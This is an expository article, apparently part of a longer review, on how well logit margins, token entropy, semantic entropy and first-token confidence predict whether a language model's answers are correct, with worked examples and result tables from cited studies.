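To compute logits, the last layer uses the hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, and an output vector w for each token. The output vectors stay the same whatever the text. The logit is the dot product h·w, which means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. For tokens a and b,

gap = h·w_a − h·w_b = h·(w_a − w_b)

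A dot product equals the two lengths multiplied together, times the cosine of the angle between the vectors. A cosine is never above 1, so the gap can't exceed the length of h times the distance between w_a and w_b. (Some models also add a constant to each token's logit, which shifts the gap by a fixed amount.)

Synonyms tend to have similar output vectors. *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) explains that training moves a word's output vector towards the hidden states of the contexts where the word appears, and synonyms appear in much the same contexts.

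Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the output vector of "television" is (2.0, 1.0) and that of "TV" is (2.1, 0.9). The two vectors are 0.14 apart.

| Hidden state | Length | Logit of "television" | Logit of "TV" | Gap | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 10.0 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| (60, 80) | 100 | 200 | 198 | 2 | 14 |
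| (70, −70) | 99 | 70 | 84 | 14 | 14 |

The output vectors for "TV" and "television" don't change from row to row, but the gap between their logits ranges from nearly 0 to 14. At a gap of 14, "TV" is over a million times as probable as "television". Close output vectors guarantee a small gap only if the hidden state also has a small norm.

Similar word vectors make a small gap between two words' logits likely, because unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. The cosine between two such directions is typically about 1 ÷ √D, where D is the number of dimensions, so with 4,096 dimensions it is about 1/64. If the hidden state has length 100 and the difference between the two word vectors has length 0.14, the gap could be as large as 14 but would typically be about 0.2. A wide gap requires the hidden state to point along that difference, and the model has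 to learn this alignment in training.

Incompatible tokens can also have similar output vectors. "1912" and "1913" appear in similar contexts, so their vectors are probably close. A model that has learned when the Titanic sank can still give them very different logits when completing that date, while one that hasn't will tend to leave them nearly tied. Two synonyms will also tend to stay nearly tied, because writers use both and training does little to separate their logits. The distance between two output vectors therefore doesn't show whether a near tie is harmless, which is a problem for any method that groups tokens by their vectors.

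### When the wrong word joins the leaders

The arrangement of the output vectors can also prevent a word from ever having the highest logit. If a word's output vector is a weighted average of other words' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't be higher than all of them. *Stolen Probability* (Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, 2020) found thousands of such words in small, older language models. In one type of model, the number fell from 6,155 to 2,064 as the vectors grew from 50 to 200 dimensions.

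Chang and McCallum found a related limit on which pairs of words can lead together. In their example, a jester has to choose whether to bow first to a king or to a woman, and the sentence breaks off just before naming the choice, so the next word should be "king" or "woman". The vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" roughly form a parallelogram, with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners. If the parallelogram were exact, then for any hidden state

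logit of "king" + logit of "woman" = logit of "queen" + logit of "man"

If "king" and "woman" both had a logit of 10, the logits of "queen" and "man" would also have to add up to 20, so at least one of them would be 10 or more. No hidden state could therefore give both "king" and "woman" higher logits than both "queen" and "man".

Real parallelograms are only approximate, so "king" and "woman" can both lead the other two words slightly. Chang and McCallum give the example of a hidden state of length 20 and a parallelogram that fails to close by a vector of length 0.01. The two sums can then differ by at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, so "king" and "woman" can't both lead the other two by more than 0.1. A longer hidden state raises this limit, just as it raises the limit on a single gap.

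To test the idea, they trained GPT-2 Small on sentences that offered a choice between two words, then tested it on new pairs. They compared the perplexity (the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better) of the ordinary output layer with that of one that replaces the single hidden state with several vectors and averages the resulting probabilities. When the two words were at opposite corners of a parallelogram, where the geometry predicts a problem, the extra vectors cut perplexity from 2.30 to 1.74. When the words were at neighbouring corners, like "king" and "queen", perplexity fell only from 2.11 to 1.92.

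In one test sentence, the speaker has visited both Paris and Germany and is about to name the favourite.

| Output layer | Paris | Germany | France | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.893 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 3.0 |
| Several vectors | 0.544 | 0.389 | 0.064 | 0.3 |

Nothing in the sentence favors Paris over Germany, so the margin should be close to zero. The ordinary layer instead gives a wide margin, and the runner-up is France, which doesn't appear in the sentence. Someone who looked only at the top two tokens would conclude that there was little uncertainty about Paris and that the main alternative was France.

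The parallelogram can't be the whole explanation. If Paris, Germany, France and Berlin formed an exact one, the product of the probabilities of Paris and Germany would equal the product for France and Berlin. The first product is 0.029. The other three words leave a probability of at most 0.029 for Berlin, so the second product is at most 0.0013. The parallelogram is therefore inexact enough that Paris and Germany could have taken the first two places. Chang and McCallum allow for other causes, noting that a model may fail to learn the right hidden state even when one exists, or that the hidden state may distort the probabilities of other words.

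The limit has little effect on ordinary web text. The extra vectors lowered GPT-2 Small's perplexity from 18.72 to 18.29, with larger gains in contexts that called for dissimilar next words. Making a model larger doesn't reliably remove the limit. Chang and McCallum measured how nearly the vectors of similar words could be built from one another, compared with those of random words. By this measure, similar words were more constrained in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J than in GPT-2 Small, although the comparison doesn't show how wide a margin either model can reach. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* that GPT-3.5 hadn't fully overcome the problem.

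Adding up probabilities by meaning doesn't fix this kind of error. Paris, Germany and France are different answers, so each forms its own meaning class, and the meaning-level margin is still 3.0.

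## How well the margin predicts correct answers, compared with entropy

Few studies compare the gap between the top two tokens with entropy on the same answers. Most instead measure the gap between two whole answers, between the first token and a much lower-ranked one, or between the letters of a multiple-choice question. The results vary with the type of gap and the task.

### The gap between two whole answers

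*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy and compared it with other measures, including the margin between a model's two most probable complete answers. Kuhn and colleagues found these answers with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial answers at each step, and subtracted the second probability from the first, as Settles and Craven did with labelled sentences. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, with a 13-billion-parameter version of OPT. Semantic entropy reached 0.77 on CoQA, though with a 30-billion-parameter model.

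Kuhn and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result: the gap ignores how large the two probabilities are, and it counts two wordings of one answer as different answers. When they read through the answers, they found that the gap was often similar whether the two answers were paraphrases or disagreed. The gap did better when they sampled the two answers, though still clearly worse than the other methods. This fits the second explanation if beam search tends to return variants of one answer. In a related comparison, adding beam search to sampling roughly halved the variety of the answers' wording, from 0.490 to 0.258.

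Answer length may be a third reason. The gap between the top two answers can't exceed the top answer's probability, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the gap is at most 0.35 for a ten-token answer and at least 0.8 for a one-token answer. CoQA has both short and long answers, so some of the variation in the gap probably reflects length.

Kuhn and colleagues' two examples don't show the failure they describe. The gap is 0.90 between "Thomas Edison." and "Edison.", and 0.36 between "Thomas." and "George." By their formula, a larger gap means more certainty, so the model correctly scores as more certain in the first case. The first pair isn't a near tie, because if two probabilities differ by 0.90, the smaller is at most 0.05. The examples would support the argument if the figures were 1 minus the gap, which would make the gaps 0.10 and 0.64, but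 they define the score as the gap itself.

This experiment is weak evidence about the margin between tokens because it used one older model and compared the probabilities of whole strings, which depend on every choice of wording.

### Ranking questions and ranking responses

Zhou and colleagues ran a much larger test on five recent reasoning models: two sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 4, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B. Each model wrote 512 responses to each of 258 questions. Sixty of the questions came from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 198 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

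They averaged four scores over all the tokens of each response. The first was the gap between the logits of the first and twentieth candidates. The second was the entropy of the top 20 candidates, negated so that a higher score means more certainty. The third was the log of the maximum probability. The fourth, self-certainty, was the average negative log-probability of the top 20, which is high when the lower-ranked candidates are very improbable.

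A model cascade can use an uncertainty score to identify questions that a model is likely to get wrong, while a program with several responses to one question can use it to identify the right response. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with two questions and ten responses to each. For one question, nine responses are right and all ten score 1. For the other, only one response is right and all ten score 0. The AUROC over all twenty responses is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because all ten responses have the same score.

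They therefore tested comparisons between responses to the same question separately from comparisons between questions. They used AUROC for the responses and the concordance index for the questions. The concordance index is the chance that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Score, averaged over the whole response | Choosing between responses | Ranking questions |
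|---|---|---|
| Gap from first to twentieth token | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log of maximum probability | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The gap beat entropy at both tasks, and every score was better at ranking questions than at choosing between responses. Part of the difference between the tasks comes from questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which count only in the ranking of questions. Leaving them out lowers the gap's figure for ranking questions from 0.740 to 0.666 and entropy's from 0.664 to 0.608.

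Most studies of uncertainty collect one answer per question and compute a single AUROC, which mainly measures how well a score ranks questions. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the responses, the gap's AUROC rose to 0.80. But in about 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong response, the two came from different questions, so the pooled figure barely reflects how well the gap can choose between responses to the same question.

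The averages also hide large differences between models.

| Model | Choosing between responses: gap | Negative entropy | Ranking questions: gap | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.674 | 0.499 | 0.764 | 0.647 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.647 | 0.502 | 0.758 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.776 | 0.774 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.568 | 0.482 | 0.732 | 0.623 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 | 0.510 | 0.668 | 0.632 |

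On both Qwen models and the larger Gemma, entropy was no better than guessing at choosing between responses, and the gap did clearly better. On the smaller Gemma, the two did about equally well, with entropy slightly better at choosing between responses. The gap's advantage over entropy in choosing between responses also varied by question set, from about 0.10 on AIME 2024 and 0.11 on AIME 2025 to only 0.04 on GPQA-Diamond.

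Computing entropy from only the top 20 tokens is unlikely to explain its poor performance. For one small model, Phi-3.5-mini, *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) reports that using the full vocabulary instead typically changed the AUROC by about 0.002.

### Measuring against a lower-ranked token

The gap in these results is between the top token and the twentieth, whereas the logit margin is between the top two. If "television" and "TV" nearly tie and every other token is far behind, the logit margin is close to zero, but the gap to the twentieth token is wide. A gap to a lower-ranked token might predict correctness better simply because that token is less likely to be a synonym of the top one.

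Zhou and colleagues tested how much the rival's rank matters, using a separate set of responses for which they had stored the top 100 logits. Moving the rival from third to eleventh place raised the average AUROC from 0.614 to 0.625 for choosing between responses and from 0.738 to 0.757 for ranking questions. Moving it further down, as far as hundredth place, made little difference.

This pattern fits the explanation from synonyms, but it doesn't prove it. The improvement came mostly from the Qwen models.

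| Model | Choosing between responses: third place | Eleventh place | Ranking questions: third place | Eleventh place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.745 | 0.786 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.642 | 0.669 | 0.721 | 0.760 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.751 | 0.749 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.590 | 0.595 | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.506 | 0.500 | 0.685 | 0.703 |

The Gemma models also choose between synonyms, so we would expect them to benefit too if synonyms were the main cause. More importantly, the test started with the gap to the third token and left out the gap to the second. Many ties between synonyms involve only two words, and the gap to the third token already avoids those. The test therefore lacks the comparison between second and third place, which would reveal the most about synonyms.

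Another explanation is that as one token's probability approaches 1, entropy and maximum probability hardly change, while the logit margin keeps growing. For example, raising the top probability from 0.999 to 0.99999 changes its log by only 0.001 but raises the minimum possible margin from 6.9 to 11.5. Average entropy therefore depends mostly on the few positions where probability is spread over several tokens, which include many harmless choices of wording. The average margin also reflects differences among the many positions where one token has nearly all the probability.

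The results fit this distinction. Self-certainty, which also keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely, scored almost the same as the gap, and maximum probability scored almost the same as entropy. Testing the gap to the second token on the same responses would help to decide between the explanations. The further its AUROC for choosing between responses fell from 0.61 towards entropy's 0.53, the more synonyms would probably matter.

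### Which tokens the average includes

The logit gap's advantage over entropy is much smaller when the average covers only part of the response. Zhou and colleagues compared averages over whole responses, which often run to many thousands of tokens, with averages over the first or last 1,000 tokens.

| Job and part of the response | Gap from first to twentieth token | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
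| Ranking questions, whole response | 0.740 | 0.664 |
| Ranking questions, first 1,000 tokens | 0.723 | 0.708 |
| Choosing between responses, whole response | 0.615 | 0.532 |
| Choosing between responses, last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.589 |

For ranking questions, the gap's lead over entropy shrinks from 0.076 when scores are averaged over the whole response to 0.015 when only the opening is scored. Most of entropy's disadvantage in ranking therefore comes from the averaging, and a developer who scored only the opening would lose little by using entropy.

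The opening of a response indicates fairly well how hard the question is for the model, but the gap over the first 1,000 tokens was no better than chance at choosing between responses (AUROC 0.500). The information about which response is right appears near the end. It isn't confined to the answer itself, since the gap over the last 1,000 tokens still had an AUROC of 0.63 after the answer was removed.

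The average also depends on what kinds of token a response contains. The gap between the first- and twentieth-ranked tokens averaged 14.6 for word-like tokens, 18.5 for punctuation and formatting, 19.6 for mathematical symbols and 23.1 for digits. In words that the vocabulary splits into two tokens, the gap averaged 15.1 for the first token and 21.4 for the second.

Correcting for the mix of tokens helped only a little. Leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers raised the gap's AUROC for choosing between responses by 0.003, and leaving out digits raised it by 0.008. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight did more for ranking questions, raising Qwen3-8B's figure from 0.767 to 0.807, but it slightly lowered the smaller Gemma's AUROC for choosing between responses. The mix of tokens adds noise to the score, but the score is still not good at identifying the right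 response once that noise is removed.

### Saving samples with the gap

Zhou and colleagues used these findings to build a sampling method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling. A common way to improve accuracy is to generate many responses to a question and take a majority vote on the answer, but this wastes computation on easy questions. Their method uses the gap over the opening tokens to decide how many responses to generate, and the gap over the closing tokens to weight each vote.

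The program generates complete responses one after another. A response qualifies if its average gap over the first 1,000 tokens reaches a threshold, and the program stops when 32 responses have qualified or it has generated 256. It then ranks all the responses with a valid answer, including those that didn't qualify, by their average gap over the last 500 tokens. The lowest-ranked response adds one vote to its answer, the next adds two, and so on, and the program picks the answer with the most votes.

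Each model needs its own threshold, which Zhou and colleagues set using questions from a different competition. The threshold was 19.0 for Qwen3-8B and 10.0 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the same average gap can be low for one model and high for another.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated, relative to 256 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 256 responses | 78.71% | 100% |
| Majority vote, 32 responses | 78.27% | 12.5% |
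| Stopping by the gap, majority vote | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Stopping by the gap, weighted vote | 79.54% | 17.6% |
| 256 responses, weighted vote | 79.71% | 100% |

The main result is higher accuracy than a 256-response majority vote with 17.6% of the tokens, but most of the saving has little to do with the gap. A plain vote over 32 responses uses even fewer tokens and is only 0.44 points less accurate than the vote over 256. Compared with the 32-response vote, stopping by the gap uses about 40% more tokens and gains 0.17 points. The weighted vote adds 1.10 points without using more tokens. Zhou and colleagues don't report a weighted vote over a fixed 32 responses, which might do nearly as well as the full method.

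These figures come from a simulation that draws on stored responses, and they don't show that the gap is better than other scores for this purpose. With 256 responses, a vote weighted by self-certainty over the whole response reached 79.63%, compared with 79.71% for the gap.

A score that improves voting only slightly may rank responses well or badly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four wrong responses share one answer and score 1 each, and one right response scores 2. The score ranks the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by four to two.

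### Margins between answer letters

Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the wording problem. If the model has to answer with a letter, a near tie between A and B is between rival answers rather than synonyms.

Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested the margin between the top two answer letters on medical exam questions. The models answered without first writing out any reasoning.

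| Model | Questions | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2,816 in English | 56.1% | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4,927 in Arabic | 43.0% | 0.646 |
| Jais-adapted-7B-chat | 2,816 in English | 36.9% | 0.600 |
| Jais-adapted-7B-chat | 4,927 in Arabic | 30.8% | 0.579 |

The margin is useful in the best of these cases, where Qwen's error rate fell from 43.9% to 9.8% when it answered only the 20% of English questions with the widest margins. The margin is a much weaker signal in the other three cases, even though the answers exclude one another, so synonyms can't be the only reason that margins predict correctness poorly. Another reason may be that models are biased towards certain letters. Jais, a model adapted for Arabic, chose C for 49% of the English questions and 60% of the Arabic ones, so some of its margins probably reflect a bias towards C more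 than medical knowledge.

Jais often answered Arabic questions with the Arabic equivalent of a letter, so each option had two tokens. Mariya added their probabilities, which changed the chosen option for 35% of the questions. Accuracy rose only from 29.7% to 30.8%, because merging equivalent tokens can't help much when the model doesn't know the answers. The AUROC of the margin fell slightly, from 0.592 to 0.579.

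*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the margin between answer letters after Qwen2.5-7B had written out its reasoning. The model answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times. Bahuguna focused on dissenting responses, which disagreed with the model's most common answer to the question. If the margin measured doubt, these responses should often have had small margins.

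The dissenting responses had a median margin of at least 20.4, which makes the chosen letter about 780 million times as probable as the next option. At least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10. Bahuguna had set minimums for both figures in advance, 15 for the median and 60% for the share, and tested them once on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

Bahuguna suggests that the reasoning has already determined the answer by the time the model writes the letter. The reasoning may lead to B in one response and C in another, with the model nearly certain of the letter each time. The model's uncertainty then appears as variation between the lines of reasoning, which the margin at the letter doesn't measure. This is an inference, because the experiment didn't observe when the answer became fixed.

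The margin was still somewhat useful for comparing questions. Across the whole set, 82.0% of right responses had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.9). When Bahuguna compared right and wrong responses to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2), so there was no detectable effect. Zhou and colleagues also found that the margin worked better for comparing questions than for choosing between responses to the same question, though in their reasoning models the gap over the answer tokens was still somewhat useful for choosing between responses, with an average AUROC of 0.633.

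The margin at the answer comes too late to show the doubt. Averaging entropy over the whole response doesn't solve this problem, because the average mixes any doubt about the answer with hundreds of choices about how to phrase the explanation. In a sample of Bahuguna's responses, which averaged about 600 tokens, mean entropy was 0.2232 nats over all tokens, 0.2237 over everything except the answer, and 0.0536 at the answer, so the average almost entirely measures the surrounding prose.

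Bahuguna's results on the margin come from one small model. The study also didn't test whether a more complicated rule, such as one combining the margin with response length, could choose between answers.

### Confident errors

A model can give a wrong answer with a wide margin for reasons unrelated to synonyms. In Mariya's test, Qwen gave its chosen option a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the English questions, which means a logit margin of at least 4.6. Of those answers, 34.4% were wrong. These errors make up about 24% of all the questions and more than half of the model's mistakes, and a program that reviewed only near ties would miss all of them.

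Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, found confident errors on questions that the model could answer correctly, so lack of knowledge explains only some errors of this kind. They selected general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly every time. They then placed harmless text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model now answered incorrectly. They measured the model's certainty by the probability of the first token, the gap between the top two probabilities at the first answer token, and semantic entropy.

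For each of the three measures, even the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones left between 10% and 40% of the errors on the confident side and many right answers on the doubtful side. Semantic entropy missed errors too, although it ignores differences in wording, so better handling of synonyms would leave many of these errors undetected.

Simhi and colleagues repeated the test with a different introductory text, and the two sets of confident errors overlapped more than chance would explain. With Llama 3.1 8B and the top-two gap as the measure of confidence, 18% of the questions in either set were in both, compared with about 2% for randomly chosen errors.

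Instruction-tuned models were more confident in their wrong answers. About 20% of the original Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. This fits the tendency of post-training to widen margins without adding knowledge.

A mistake earlier in the text can also lead to a confident error. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* replaced the result of one step in chains of arithmetic problems with a wrong number and let the model continue. A model that calculates correctly from a wrong number can assign a high probability to every token it writes. A simple classifier using the model's hidden state detected the wrong number with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models, but no score based on the output probabilities exceeded 0.70.

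Another test measured how well these scores predicted which false numbers would lead to a wrong final answer. The figures below are AUROCs for that task.

| Model | Mean gap between top two probabilities | Highest token entropy | Mean negative log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.621 | 0.500 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning mode | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

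The gap appears to beat entropy on the two Llama models, but the table is hard to trust. According to a footnote, the table reverses the sign of the gap, so a figure above 0.5 should mean that narrow gaps went with failure. A narrow gap normally goes with a high negative log-probability, so the first and third columns should fall on the same side of 0.5. Instead they fall on opposite sides, and each pair adds up to about 1 (0.585 and 0.417, 0.621 and 0.411). More likely, the table shows the gap without the reversal, which would mean the models had slightly wider gaps when they went on to fail.

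The entropy figures are odd too. An AUROC of exactly 0.500 results when every score ties, which is unlikely for the highest entropy in a piece of text. The classifier that detected the false numbers well didn't predict failure either, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, so the task may be very hard.

### When the margin does better than entropy

The strongest evidence that a gap predicts correct answers better than entropy comes from long responses, with the score averaged over every token. Zhou and colleagues found this advantage in four of five models, but they measured the gap between the top token and the twentieth-ranked one. There is less evidence for the margin between the top two tokens, and it is mixed.

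The margin did better than entropy in *UCCI*, where the output had a fixed format, but entropy was better at judging early predictions in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Self-Supervised Early Exits*. This may be because an unfinished prediction can be spread over many candidates, and the margin doesn't measure that spread.

The margin and entropy seem about equally informative across a mixture of ordinary question-answering tasks. In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to use 31 features to detect false answers by Mistral 7B, using 7,617 questions from seven datasets. The mean logit margin accounted for 2.3% of the classifier's feature importance, and the top two token-entropy features accounted for 2.2% each. These percentages measure how much the classifier relied on each feature alongside the others, not how well the feature works alone. Token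 entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.544, while all the features together reached 0.812.

Neither the margin nor entropy is reliable enough to use on a model without first testing it on that model. *Entropy Sentinel* reports an AUROC of 0.92 for entropy with Qwen3 4B on MATH, a set of competition problems, but several entropy statistics performed close to chance with Qwen3 8B.

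## Estimating uncertainty by sampling several answers

A program can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree, instead of reading the logits at one position. The best-known method of this kind is Kuhn and colleagues' semantic entropy, which counts only differences in meaning.

### From samples to an entropy

The program samples several answers, usually about ten, and groups those that have the same meaning. It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and computes the entropy over the groups.

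The sorting relies on entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, so "She studied art" and "She studied painting" stay apart. Kuhn and colleagues judged entailment with DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the one being tested. They put the question in front of each answer, because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything, while "What is the capital of France? Paris" means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

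Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the calculation with three answers to that question.

| Answer | Probability | Probability of its group |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| It's Paris | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| London | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Grouping the answers reduces the entropy from 0.94 (0.347 + 0.367 + 0.230) to 0.33 (0.095 + 0.230). The margin between the top two answers changes even more, rising from log(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.22 to log(0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 2.20.

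Kuhn and colleagues' formula for estimating this figure from samples is doubtful because it averages the groups' negative log-probabilities with equal weight. In the Paris example it gives 1.20, because London counts as much as Paris. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) rescales the group probabilities to add up to one and weights each negative log-probability by its group's probability, which gives 0.33 again.

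Farquhar and colleagues also describe a discrete version, which replaces a group's probability with its share of the samples. If nine of ten answers mean Paris and one means London, the entropy is 0.33. This version needs only the text of the answers. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) calls semantic entropy unreliable because the probabilities of answers can shift a lot when someone slightly perturbs the model. The objection also applies to the discrete version, since the same probabilities determine how often each answer turns up.

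### Why sampling handles paraphrase

The margin compares tokens before the model has finished its answer. In the Paris example, the competing first tokens would be "Paris" and "It". These aren't synonyms, so comparing them wouldn't show that both lead to the same answer. With sampling, the model finishes each answer before the program compares them.

Suppose a model is asked who fought for the king in the English Civil War, and its ten sampled answers are five "Royalists" and five "Cavaliers". These mean the same thing, so they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. Five "Royalists" and five "Parliamentarians" would form two groups, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The logit margin could be close to zero in both cases.

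Sampling has a further advantage with models that write out their reasoning. Bahuguna found that dissenting responses usually had very wide margins at the answer letter, apparently because the reasoning had already determined the answer. With sampling, the model generates its reasoning from the start each time, so if different lines of reasoning lead to B and C, both letters appear among the samples.

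### The results of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 8,000 questions from TriviaQA, sampling ten answers to each from the 30-billion-parameter OPT model. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for length-normalized entropy, which does not group answers by meaning. On the conversational questions of CoQA, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. The number of groups alone had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, where the samples formed 1.89 groups on average when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

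DeBERTa's judgements matched hand-made labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, its accuracy on CoQA fell to 61% because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage, and ungrouped entropy then predicted errors better than grouped entropy. At a very low temperature, the samples differ too little. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5.

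Farquhar and colleagues found a larger advantage in their *Nature* study. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions and averaged the results over all 30 combinations.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

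A lead of 0.10 over ungrouped entropy is about four times the lead on TriviaQA in 2023, probably in part because the answers were longer. Most reference answers in TriviaQA are a word or a short phrase, while Farquhar and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, which can be reworded in far more ways. They also used a stronger judge of entailment, GPT-3.5, so grouping may have worked better.

Grouping by entailment can also separate answers that a reader would accept as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998". The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in two groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable, which entropy computed without grouping did not do.

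### Long answers

Two accurate biographies of the same person may not entail each other, because they can mention different facts. Resampling a single sentence doesn't help much, since the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when two true continuations, such as "1912" and "April", tie for the top logit.

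Farquhar and colleagues broke each text into single claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer, and the original model gave three new answers to each question. They then computed the discrete semantic entropy over those answers and the claim, and averaged it over the claim's questions. Because each question has only four answers, counting the claim, its entropy can take just five values.

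They tested this method on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. The method detected false claims better than simply asking the model whether each claim was true. It also did better than a version of that question that first showed the model alternative answers, although that version was slightly more accurate once the most doubtful 20% of claims were discarded.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to claims with less computation. The program samples 25 responses to the original prompt and sorts them into those that entail the claim, those that contradict it and those that do neither. The score is the entropy over these three groups, and a high score marks the claim as probably false. But the entropy is zero if all 25 responses contradict the claim or none of them mentions it, just as it is when all 25 support it. Using the share of supporting responses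 instead would distinguish full support from the other two cases.

### What the samples cost

If a model generates ten samples in addition to the answer shown to the user, it writes eleven answers instead of one. This takes very little extra computation for a one-word reply, but a reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens per answer would write 110,000.

Grouping the answers takes less computation than generating them. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree and 45 if they all differ, with each comparison run in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues found this computation negligible with DeBERTa, but it matters more if a large model judges the entailment, as in the *Nature* study. Splitting text into claims multiplies the number of both answers and comparisons. The biographies had about seven claims each, so even one question per claim, with three answers per question, would add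 21 answers per biography.

Drawing fewer samples takes less compute but is more likely to miss alternative answers. If a model gives a second answer with probability 0.1, the chance of never seeing it in n samples is 0.9ⁿ, which is 73% for three samples and 35% for ten. Getting that chance below 5% takes 29 samples. Kuhn and colleagues gained little from going beyond ten, perhaps because finding such a rare answer seldom helps predict whether the main answer is right.

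Other work tries to avoid sampling. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues designed to obtain the same signal with less compute. The probes are small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's hidden states.

### Reading the first token instead

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, asked whether ten samples add anything to what the first token of a single answer already shows. Their program generates one answer by greedy decoding and finds its first content-bearing token, skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:". It takes the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to one, and computes

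first-token confidence = 1 − entropy ÷ log 100

The result is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely.

The study compared the gap between the top two logits with agreement among ten sampled answers, measured as the share that had the same meaning as the greedy answer. This measure is simpler than semantic entropy but uses entailment in the same way to group answers by meaning. The study also measured the share of samples whose wording matched the greedy answer exactly after routine clean-up. The figures are AUROCs on 1,000 questions from each of two sets of short factual questions.

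| Questions and model | First-token confidence | Same meaning, ten samples | Same wording, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.866 |
| PopQA, Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| PopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.857 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral 7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.718 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.758 |
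| Mean | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.791 |

First-token confidence had a higher AUROC than agreement in meaning in all six rows and required about one eleventh as much generation. The difference was statistically significant in three rows (Mistral and Qwen on PopQA, and Qwen on TriviaQA), so Gabriel and Wang conclude only that first-token confidence matches agreement in meaning. The two scores also contain much of the same information. Their correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised the AUROC of first-token confidence by 0.021 on average.

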